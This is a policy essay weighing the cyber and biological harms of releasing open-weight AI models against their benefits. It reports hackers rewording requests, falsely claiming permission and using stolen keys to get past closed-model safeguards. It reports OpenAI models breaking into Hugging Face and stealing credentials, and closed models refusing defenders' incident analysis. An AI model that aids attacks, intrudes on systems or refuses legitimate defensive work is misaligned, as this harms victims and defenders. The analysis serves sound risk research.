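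Closed developers also miss a lot of misuse. The hacker in Addis Ababa ran more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When that happened, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission. Other attackers use access keys stolen from paying customers, so their requests appear to come from those customers. One criminal business sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

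AI may also make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Investigators often link attacks by the tools they share, but Uren (2026) reports in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* that a Chinese espionage group used AI to expand its collection of malware. If hackers can easily produce new tools, their old ones become less useful for identifying them. Skill is also a weaker clue, since Anthropic found amateurs running campaigns that once required a professional team.

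These gaps mostly make it hard to identify the model and the attacker, but the damage is much easier to see. A hospital that cannot treat patients will notice, whichever model the hackers used. A large rise in ransomware or sabotage should therefore be visible even if nobody can say how much of it came from open models. Successful espionage is an exception, because the victim may not notice it for years.

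### Whether monitoring deterred attackers

In June 2026 the security writer Joshua Saxe argued that attackers had been held back because the developers of closed models logged everything they did. Hackers could create fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but if an account was later discovered, investigators would learn their methods, goals and targets from the logs. Saxe thought GLM-5.2 had removed this risk, because it was the first widely respected open-weight model capable of long tasks and hackers could run it privately. He expected criminals to begin selling access to private copies, and thought the breakthrough in automated hacking would probably come before the end of the year.

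Some hackers avoid closed models because of their safeguards. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers want Western models but find them much harder to misuse than DeepSeek. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to Claude and OpenAI's models through a third party to make the requests harder to trace. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company later disabled an account it believes belonged to the same person.

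But this hacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek, which could have logged them all. The hacker seems to have cared more about avoiding refusals and bans than about leaving records, or perhaps did not expect a Chinese company to act on them.

Other attackers used Claude despite the logs, including those behind the state-backed campaign of 2025 and the hacker in Addis Ababa. Anthropic was still shutting down malicious operations in August, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. One criminal described in its report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt failed, but it shows that some criminals will go to considerable trouble to get a better closed model even when open ones are free.

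Stolen access keys help explain this. They give hackers some of the privacy that Saxe associates with open models, and they let hackers use a more capable model at someone else's expense. The developer can still detect and cancel a stolen key, but one group of attackers kept using theirs for about three weeks.

Hackers had also started using open models before GLM-5.2 was released. The DeepSeek session that Unit 42 recovered took place more than a month earlier, which doesn't fit a sharp change in June. GLM-5.2 may have made private use attractive to more people. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to get past the model's safeguards.

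The hackers discussing the model on forums may not be able to use it well. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who described those discussions to Axios, said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was not very good and that few hackers had the skill to expand their attacks greatly with AI. In July, Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs told Axios he expected hackers to spend the next few months making their existing operations cheaper and faster before trying anything new.

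Public statistics can't show whether attacks increased because of GLM-5.2. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10% before the model existed. Most of these attempts fail, so an important change in the few that succeed could go unnoticed in the totals. Disclosures of software flaws jumped in July 2026, but Epoch AI attributes at least part of such increases to flaws becoming easier to find. Its data also include published flaws that nobody has attacked. The doubling reported by TeamT5 is the most striking figure, but TeamT5 connects it mainly with DeepSeek.

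Saxe's explanation probably holds for hackers who worry about bans or arrest and have the skill to run their own model. For other hackers, safeguards on closed models have been a nuisance they could often get past with a lie or a stolen key. DeepSeek and Claude appear in published cases much more often than GLM-5.2, so the cases don't yet show the sudden change Saxe expected. But investigators would be least likely to see private use of GLM-5.2.

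### How close attacks have come to a severe incident

The attacks that came closest to stopping essential services targeted water and power. Hackers struck more than 100 American water facilities in July 2026, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the Center for AI Safety. In August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against the small computers that control industrial equipment. CISA said the code greatly reduced the time and expertise they needed, TechRadar reports.

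Also in July, an attack shut down a British power plant for four days. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant* reports that the plant was a small generator and that the government said there had been no risk to the wider energy system. The Center for AI Safety says that Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI in attacks on both Britain and the United States. CISA did not say who was behind the American attacks, and none of these accounts names an AI model.

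Low-effort attacks on water systems could add up to a severe incident. Each facility serves a small area, so attacking one by hand brings little reward for the work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, argues that AI changes this by letting hackers attack many facilities at the same time. Disruptions that would be brief on their own would be far more serious if a hundred happened together and the operators couldn't restore service.

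Attackers can also reach many organisations by breaking into a company that serves them. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used Claude while breaking into a software supplier and then took data from thousands of its customers. The Change Healthcare attack had shown how much damage an attack can do when many organisations depend on one company. This attacker stole data but did not shut the supplier down, so the attacker's aims may have limited the damage more than the model's ability did.

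Six months is a short time in which to detect a rise in severe incidents, even if open models have caused one. To use invented numbers, if such incidents normally happened once every two years and open models doubled that rate, the chance of a six-month period without one would fall only from about 78% to 61%.

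## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders have AI too, which may be one reason nobody has traced a severe incident to an open-weight model. The July open letter asserts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. This may be true for finding flaws, since AI has already helped software makers find thousands. But a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix, and AI has done much less to speed up installation.

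### The race to fix a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use might check that it is real and report it privately to the program's maintainers. They then have to write, test and publish a patch, and every hospital has to install it. An attacker who gets one exploit working before a hospital installs the patch can break in.

Publishing a patch helps attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw, as in the earlier Chrome example. To limit the danger, researchers by convention keep a flaw's details secret for 90 days after finding it, or for about 45 days after the patch if one comes out sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Secrecy works less well when thousands of people can run a model that may find the same flaw.

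Finding flaws faster makes some computers safer and others less safe, depending on how quickly their owners install patches. In the invented example below, attackers discover two flaws a year before anyone else, and can use each one until the owner installs a patch. Defenders discover the rest, which attackers can exploit only after studying the patch.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Days until maintainers patch a flaw that attackers found first | 100 | 20 |
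| Flaws that defenders find and patch each year | 10 | 40 |
| Days attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit | 30 | 1 |

Exposure here means the number of days on which attackers could use a flaw, added up over all flaws. Before AI, a computer that installs every patch after one day has a yearly exposure of 2 × (100 + 1) = 202 days, all from the two flaws that attackers found first. With AI, its exposure falls to 2 × (20 + 1) = 42 days.

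If a computer's owner takes 120 days to install a patch, its exposure before AI is 2 × (100 + 120) + 10 × (120 − 30) = 1,340 days. With AI, it rises to 2 × (20 + 120) + 40 × (120 − 1) = 5,040 days. On these numbers, AI reduces exposure for owners who install patches in under five days and increases it for those who take longer than five.

The example exaggerates the harm to slow owners, because attackers never exploit most patched flaws. The harm may also be temporary. If programs contain a limited number of serious flaws, defenders will eventually run short of new ones to patch, and Anthropic expects software to end up much safer after a risky period. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months, but she was writing about that risky period.

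Many owners take far longer than five days. NotPetya still spread widely 105 days after Microsoft had released the patch against EternalBlue.

### Saxe's case for wide access

Joshua Saxe, who had called GLM-5.2 an emergency in June, was more hopeful about defenders on 1 July. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more chips to run AI on. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it for flaws before releasing it.

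In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe says he thinks defenders have more to gain than attackers because they were already losing. He recalls that penetration testers, who try to break in so that a company can learn from it, succeeded alarmingly often at his employers long before modern AI. If skilled attackers could already get in almost anywhere, a better tool adds little for them. He also argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should by now have caused a visible surge in breaches.

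If attackers don't need new flaws, finding and fixing thousands of them won't stop many attacks. Saxe seems to accept this, because he puts more routine work first: closing off public access to administrator pages, requiring a second proof of identity at login, replacing outdated software and repairing broken logs. AI can help with all of this, but someone in each organisation still has to do it.

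Metasploit and Kali Linux, two collections of hacking tools, raised the same fears when they appeared, and Saxe says experience showed that they helped defenders more than attackers. But those tools needed a skilled user, whereas the hacker in Addis Ababa got into at least 14 companies with instructions that were often vague.

The bigger weakness in his case is that it counts all defenders together. Attackers can target a small hospital, which has few chips and no control over the software in its scanners, rather than Microsoft, which has plenty of chips and controls Windows.

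Most of Saxe's argument also supports wide access to closed models rather than open weights. He wants closed developers to offer their models' best hacking abilities widely while watching for abuse, which he thinks would give defenders an unfair advantage. He concedes that stronger open weights would help attackers work unseen. He still wants American companies to release them, because he fears that most AI in democracies will otherwise run on models that China's government indirectly controls, and that those models will run commands on important servers. He considers this danger much larger than the help to attackers, but he doesn't estimate either.

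Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defence. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants tests before release to settle it. His example is biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. Software is different, because a company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight. The comparison with biology fits best where patches spread slowly, as in hospitals and factories that have to check each update before using it. Tests before release are unlikely to settle the question, because they can measure how well a model writes exploits but not how soon a hospital will update its computers.

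Some writers think the balance hardly matters for policy, because governments can't keep strong models from criminals anyway. Lawfare has published the view that trying to do so is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. Even if that is right, the time they have to do it still matters, and a delay of a few months between closed and open models is useful only if people spend it installing patches.

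### Thousands of flaws and few patches

By 22 May 2026, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox users benefited from these fixes without having access to Mythos.

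Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published how many serious flaws had reached each stage.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers also confirmed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
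| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive them straight away. Across all severity levels, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (about 6%), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

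The rate is low partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. Several maintainers also told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did much better. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7.

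Z.ai has looked for flaws on a similar scale. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis dated 18 August, counted 1,097 of these as critical or high severity. Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53 and was keeping the rest secret while maintainers worked on them.

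Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about ten days later. Unless maintainers had patched nearly all of those flaws by then, anyone who downloaded the model could use it to look for the rest. Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to write a typical patch, judging by Anthropic's average, but it left users almost no time to install one. The usual 90-day period for keeping flaws secret would have lasted into November.

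Attackers and defenders both have to sort through a model's findings to identify real flaws. *GLM-5.3* cites the research behind the CyberGym test, in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days after people examined them. But an attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, whereas maintainers have to go through every report.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers noticed several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. In 2026, researchers at Calif built working exploits with some help from AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). Two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

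Fixing them took months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, attributed the delay in fixing one flaw to a shortage of specialists and its habit of deciding by consensus. The project planned to give the largest web hosts the fixes privately and then publish them for everyone, but details leaked first, and it had to bring the public release forward to 21 October.

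InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Whoever made the attempt already knew more than the leak revealed. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

For website owners, the work began when the patches came out. According to InfoQ, they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right version and how to check that it had installed. PHP is also part of products from Cisco and Oracle, whose customers needed fixes from those companies. Some owners shut down their websites as a precaution. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline.

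The widespread break-ins that people feared did not happen. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to experts interviewed for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). The first well-documented successful attacks, on 24 and 25 October, were on honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Unit 42 reported a break-in at a European government agency, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

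Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that within days the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks and Dream had found 24 hacked firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. Dream blamed a Chinese hacker, who had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 in four countries. The hacker needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. Two of the hacked firewalls seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the hacker concentrated on those.

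Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. US federal agencies had until 29 October to install it. Dream also found evidence that the hacker had used DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code. It isn't clear what each tool contributed, so the case doesn't show that the attacks depended on open-weight models.

Defenders did well here because the biggest hosts had the fixes early and the flaws were hard to exploit, which may not be the case next time. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That is difficult to answer because the rush to patch may have prevented the attacks that people feared. The first fix was also incomplete. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the PHP project patched seven more critical problems on 19 November,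 including one that remained from PHP2Shell. Owners who had updated in October therefore had to update again.

Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint said that very large organisations were patching immediately and that small and medium-sized businesses would suffer most (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The invented example shows the same division between fast and slow owners. Whittaker writes that PHP's bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

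### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed AI for a different defensive job, working out what OpenAI's models had done during their attack on the company. The models had uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of its servers. They had also stolen passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

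The company's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious events, detected the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the closed models Claude Opus and Fable then refused to analyse it. Staff used GLM-5.2, running on their own machines, to rebuild the timeline, separate real damage from decoys and work out which passwords and keys the intruders had touched.

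In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. It is a good example, but a monitoring system that was already running detected the attack, and GLM-5.2 helped investigate it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

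Vetted access could have solved part of the problem. Since May, Anthropic has had a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified. A company that joined before an attack could probably have used a closed model to analyse its logs. But it would still have had to send those logs, including any passwords and private data in them, to another company during an emergency.

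But defenders don't need the newest weights to get this benefit. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough to read the logs. Hugging Face could have done the same work even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3.

### Who is left out of vetted access

Software makers can get most of what they need from closed models. They want the strongest model available, they usually have a legal department that can sign an agreement, and their fixes reach customers who never used the model. Vetted access also gives them a head start over attackers, who would receive open weights on the same day they did.

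The schemes are small, though. Project Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so most countries probably have no member. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills. That suits a bank better than a student or a volunteer who maintains a small program. Saxe thinks this is a serious loss, because graduate students did much of the early work on fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs.

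People outside the schemes can still use ordinary closed models, which Anthropic says can find large numbers of flaws. Even without Mythos, researchers could already find many of the same bugs, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But refusals can interrupt this work, as they did for Provos, and a government can end it. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, everyone lost access for 18 days, including defenders who relied on it.

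Open weights matter most to defenders who have to keep their data private, can't pass the vetting for closed models or can't risk losing access to them. A security team in a country that the US government distrusts may face all three problems. For such a team, an open model some months old is much better than nothing, although its attackers can run the same model.

A small hospital gains little directly from either a scheme like Glasswing or an open-weight model like GLM-5.3. It is unlikely to qualify for the scheme, and even if it rented a server to run the model, it would need someone who could judge the model's findings and act on them. It depends on its suppliers to fix their software, and on having someone free to install each fix the week it is released.

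## Weighing the expected harm against the benefits

A small hospital may gain nothing from an open-weight model and still lose money to a criminal who uses one. People elsewhere may gain more from the model than the hospital loses. Deciding whether the release is worth the harm requires estimating how much harm it adds and what its benefits are worth, and then judging whether gains to some people can justify losses to others.

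### Building the calculation

The harm that a release adds through severe incidents is roughly the product of four numbers:

Added harm = severe incidents per year × fractional increase due to the release × average loss × years until equal capability would have been available anyway

The incident rate and the average loss are the values without the release, and the fractional increase reflects how much the released model helps attackers. The number of years matters because a release stops adding harm once attackers could have got an equally capable model elsewhere.

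Suppose the world would have two severe incidents a year without the release, each costing $5 billion on average. Suppose also that the release increases the number of incidents by 20%, and that a rival would have published an equally capable model half a year later. With these invented numbers, the added harm is 2 × 0.2 × $5 billion × 0.5 = $1 billion. If nobody would have published an equal model for five years, it would be $10 billion.

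Half a year is a reasonable figure for one developer, though it may be too long given how soon GLM-5.3 followed Kimi K3. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) advises developers who set danger thresholds for their models to count only the harm from the first 6–12 months, because attackers can switch to other companies' open models once those catch up. The five-year figure better fits a government that can restrict every release.

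A rare catastrophe needs a separate term, because an average based on ordinary incidents leaves it out. Suppose the release also adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm from such an attack is $1 billion a year, or $0.5 billion over half a year and $5 billion over five years. Adding this to the harm from ordinary incidents raises the totals to $1.5 billion over half a year and $15 billion over five years.

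### Which inputs decide the answer

Doubling any of the four main inputs doubles the result, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the inputs people know least about. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their values in the half-year example. The first four rows leave out the catastrophe.

| Input | Low value | Added harm | High value | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
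| Severe incidents per year | 0.5 | $0.25 billion | 4 | $2 billion |
| Increase due to the release | 1% | $0.05 billion | 200% | $10 billion |
| Average loss | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Time until equal capability | 1 month | $0.17 billion | 5 years | $10 billion |
| Added yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack | 0.01% | $1.05 billion | 1% | $6 billion |

Past attacks give some idea of the incident rate and the average loss. Nobody has measured how much a release increases the harm, and one could reasonably defend any figure from 1% to 200%. The chance of a catastrophe is just as hard to estimate. An event with a 0.1% yearly chance would probably not happen in a century, so the historical record is too short to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

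Errors in the inputs also multiply. If all four main inputs are too low by a factor of two, the true figure is $16 billion, and if they are all too high by the same factor, it is about $60 million. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that experts find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones, but that nobody knows whether this advantage remains when an analyst combines the answers. The inputs also affect each other, because a very profitable attack attracts imitators and one that causes large losses leads its victims to improve their defences.

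### Published estimates for hacking

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break down the yearly harm differently. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances that the individual steps succeed.

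A modest improvement in a model could cause a large increase in harm. If a hypothetical attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance to 70% at every step, about 17% succeed, more than five times as many.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of nine scenarios. It reduced expected harm in espionage by the most capable states and in ransomware attacks on large companies, on the reasoning that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But most of the estimates came from experts simulated by a language model. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and some of their estimates of the increase were at least ten times larger than the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for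 decisions. Their analysis also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which fits open weights well, and does not model how defenders would respond.

Halstead and Righetti studied a narrower danger, worms that destroy or lock data as they spread, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They think the main thing stopping less skilled hackers from releasing such worms is the lack of an "elite exploit", one that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, takes control of the computer and works on widely used software. In a small survey, they asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to imagine that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months.

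Halstead and Righetti's risk model suggests that the first major worm would then cause roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in extra expected harm. Over half a year, that is $0.5 billion to $5 billion, which includes the invented $1 billion. Under the same assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median forecaster at 15%. Both estimates were at least three times as high as those made without the improvement in AI.

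The respondents gave much larger figures for the total damage from all such worms. The median expert's estimate rose from $15 billion a year to $67 billion, and the median forecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausibly high, because large worms since 2009 have cost about $1 billion a year on average.

Rare catastrophes account for part of that difference. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance of worms causing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, even without better AI. That possibility adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. Yet Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage from one worm, based on a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would have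 to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause even $100 billion in damage. An attack causing $1 trillion in damage would be far worse than either, so a 0.1% yearly chance of one may be much too high.

These worm estimates probably overstate how much harm open release adds compared with closed release. The survey compares a world with highly capable open models to one in which AI stops improving, so the difference includes harm that attackers could have done with closed models. When Halstead and Righetti asked about closed models with safeguards, the median respondents expected less risk than with open weights but disagreed widely about how much less.

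It isn't clear whether any open model meets the survey's condition yet. In July 2026 Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would meet it if somebody released its weights. The following month, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws, but a hacker who wanted to launch a new worm would usually have to find a flaw as well as exploit it.

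### Ordinary cybercrime

A calculation based on severe incidents leaves out most cybercrime, which consists of many smaller losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the total cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals, then adds spending on defence. It includes online fraud but not interruptions to business, which can be a large part of the cost of a severe incident.

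On this estimate, a 0.4% rise in cybercrime lasting half a year would cost $1 billion, as much as all the added severe incidents in the invented example. A 20% rise over a full year would cost $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think existing data are too poor to detect such increases directly. A release could therefore do most of its harm through thousands of extra thefts and frauds that nobody connects with it, and people who look only for severe incidents could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

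### Subtracting the harm that defenders prevent

Defenders can also use released weights, so the calculation has to subtract the harm they prevent. If they used the new model to prevent 5% of the severe incidents in the example, they would save $0.25 billion over half a year. If they prevented more than 20%, the release would reduce the harm from severe incidents overall.

Protection for defenders should count as a benefit of releasing a model's weights only if they could not have got it otherwise. For example, finding a flaw shouldn't count if the software maker could have found it with a closed model or an older open one.

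The balance is also likely to change over time. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to increase the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months, while people install patches. They think defenders could start to benefit after 6–12 months, as programs that developers have checked with AI replace older ones. A calculation covering six months would therefore include most of the dangerous period but miss much of the later improvement. One covering five years that assumes a constant 20% increase could count harm that better software would have prevented. But if a more capable model comes out every few months, each one may start another dangerous period before the last has ended.

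### What the benefits are worth

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones. Open models in use that year actually saved their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

Both figures are based on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models and handled around 1% of the market or less. For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. Switching to the open model wherever they found one would have cut spending by about 70%, and they applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market. To value the open models already in use, they calculated how much more users of those models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good.

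The $24.8 billion figure probably overstates the possible savings. Customers may have good reasons to pay more for a closed model, such as better reliability, the cost of rebuilding their software around another model, or having a company to sue if something goes wrong. Part of what customers save is also lost income for the companies selling closed models, so society as a whole gains less than customers save.

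The smaller estimate leaves out important benefits, including the value of models that people run on their own computers, the value of fine-tuning and what other developers learn from open models. It also leaves out any reduction in the price of closed models due to competition from open ones.

The savings estimate is also out of date. Open models handled about 20% of the text on OpenRouter in the 2025 study, but Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a more recent share of 69.1%. If the savings had grown in proportion, they would now be about $1.2 billion to $4.3 billion a year, before counting any growth in the market. This adjustment is crude because the newer customers may have had cheaper closed models to choose from.

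Even the updated figure covers the benefit of all open models, while the harm calculation covers only one additional release. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, its users could still have chosen GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Comparing the total benefit of open models with the harm from one release would make almost any release look worthwhile.

Wider economic studies have the same problem on a larger scale. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they cite research on open-source software, which may add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Across the world economy, that is more than $2 trillion a year, which exceeds every estimate of harm from hacking given so far. But that figure covers a huge body of software built over decades, so it is little help in estimating the benefit of one AI model.

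Nobody has put a convincing price on privacy or on protection against concentrated power, but we can calculate how much they would have to be worth to offset the harm. The hypothetical release causes $1.25 billion of net harm over half a year, including the possible catastrophe and after subtracting the harm defenders prevent. If 10 million people used the model, each would have to value it at $125 more than the best older open model. That is very little to a dissident whose messages could send her to prison, but she may be just as safe with the older model.

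### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

In a 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt weighed the expected harm against the benefits for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than offering such models only in closed form with good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, including wider economic damage, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

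Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. For 100,000 expected deaths, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, roughly three times as much, unless some of the deaths come from worse pandemics.

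GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates fewer deaths under different assumptions. It considers AI that enables another 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a single person causing an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1%, which means 12,000 more expected deaths a year. GovAI values each life at roughly $8 million, which puts this harm at about $100 billion, the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

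Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were large enough to justify such losses. To justify them, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models in closed form. He still thought release was probably better on balance, partly because safety research on open models might reduce the risk of AI takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction would matter a great deal.

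With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.00125 percentage points would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could measure such a small change. Greenblatt also acknowledged that open models might increase the danger by helping more people develop powerful AI. His conclusion therefore depends little on the death toll and mostly on a judgement about whether open models make takeover more or less likely.

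He refused to campaign for release because it meant "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thought a company that released such a model would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

Much of this does not apply to hacking. Severe hacks mostly cost money, and victims can often restore their computers from backups, whereas nobody can reverse deaths in a pandemic. Severe hacks also happen already, so an analyst can start from a known rate and estimate an increase, while engineered pandemics have hardly any record to start from.

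Releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking could reduce takeover risk, but an analyst can count that benefit only once. If the same model also helps people make biological weapons, the benefit has to outweigh both kinds of harm combined. Researchers can do some of their safety work on smaller open models, which would reduce the benefit of releasing the most capable one.

### Four ways to decide

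People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to release a model. In the half-year example, expected harm is $1.5 billion, including the possible catastrophe, and defenders prevent $0.25 billion of harm. Suppose the other benefits are worth $2 billion, so the total gain is $2.25 billion.

| Decision rule | How it applies to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $2.25 billion in gains exceeds $1.5 billion in harm | Release |
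| Precaution | The developer has to show that it can control the risk of a $1 trillion attack | Withhold until it can |
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 per year | The added chance of a $1 trillion attack is 1 in 1,000 per year | Withhold |
| Compensation | Victims should receive the $1.5 billion that they are expected to lose | Release if somebody will pay |

Expected value favours release here, but only while the added yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack is below 0.25%. Nobody can tell 0.1% from 0.25%, so the result is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Extending the example from half a year to five years multiplies harm and benefits equally, so the larger side stays larger but a mistake costs more. Harm and benefits would not grow equally if criminals could soon get the same ability through stolen access to a closed model, because the open weights would stop adding harm while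 honest users continued to benefit from them.

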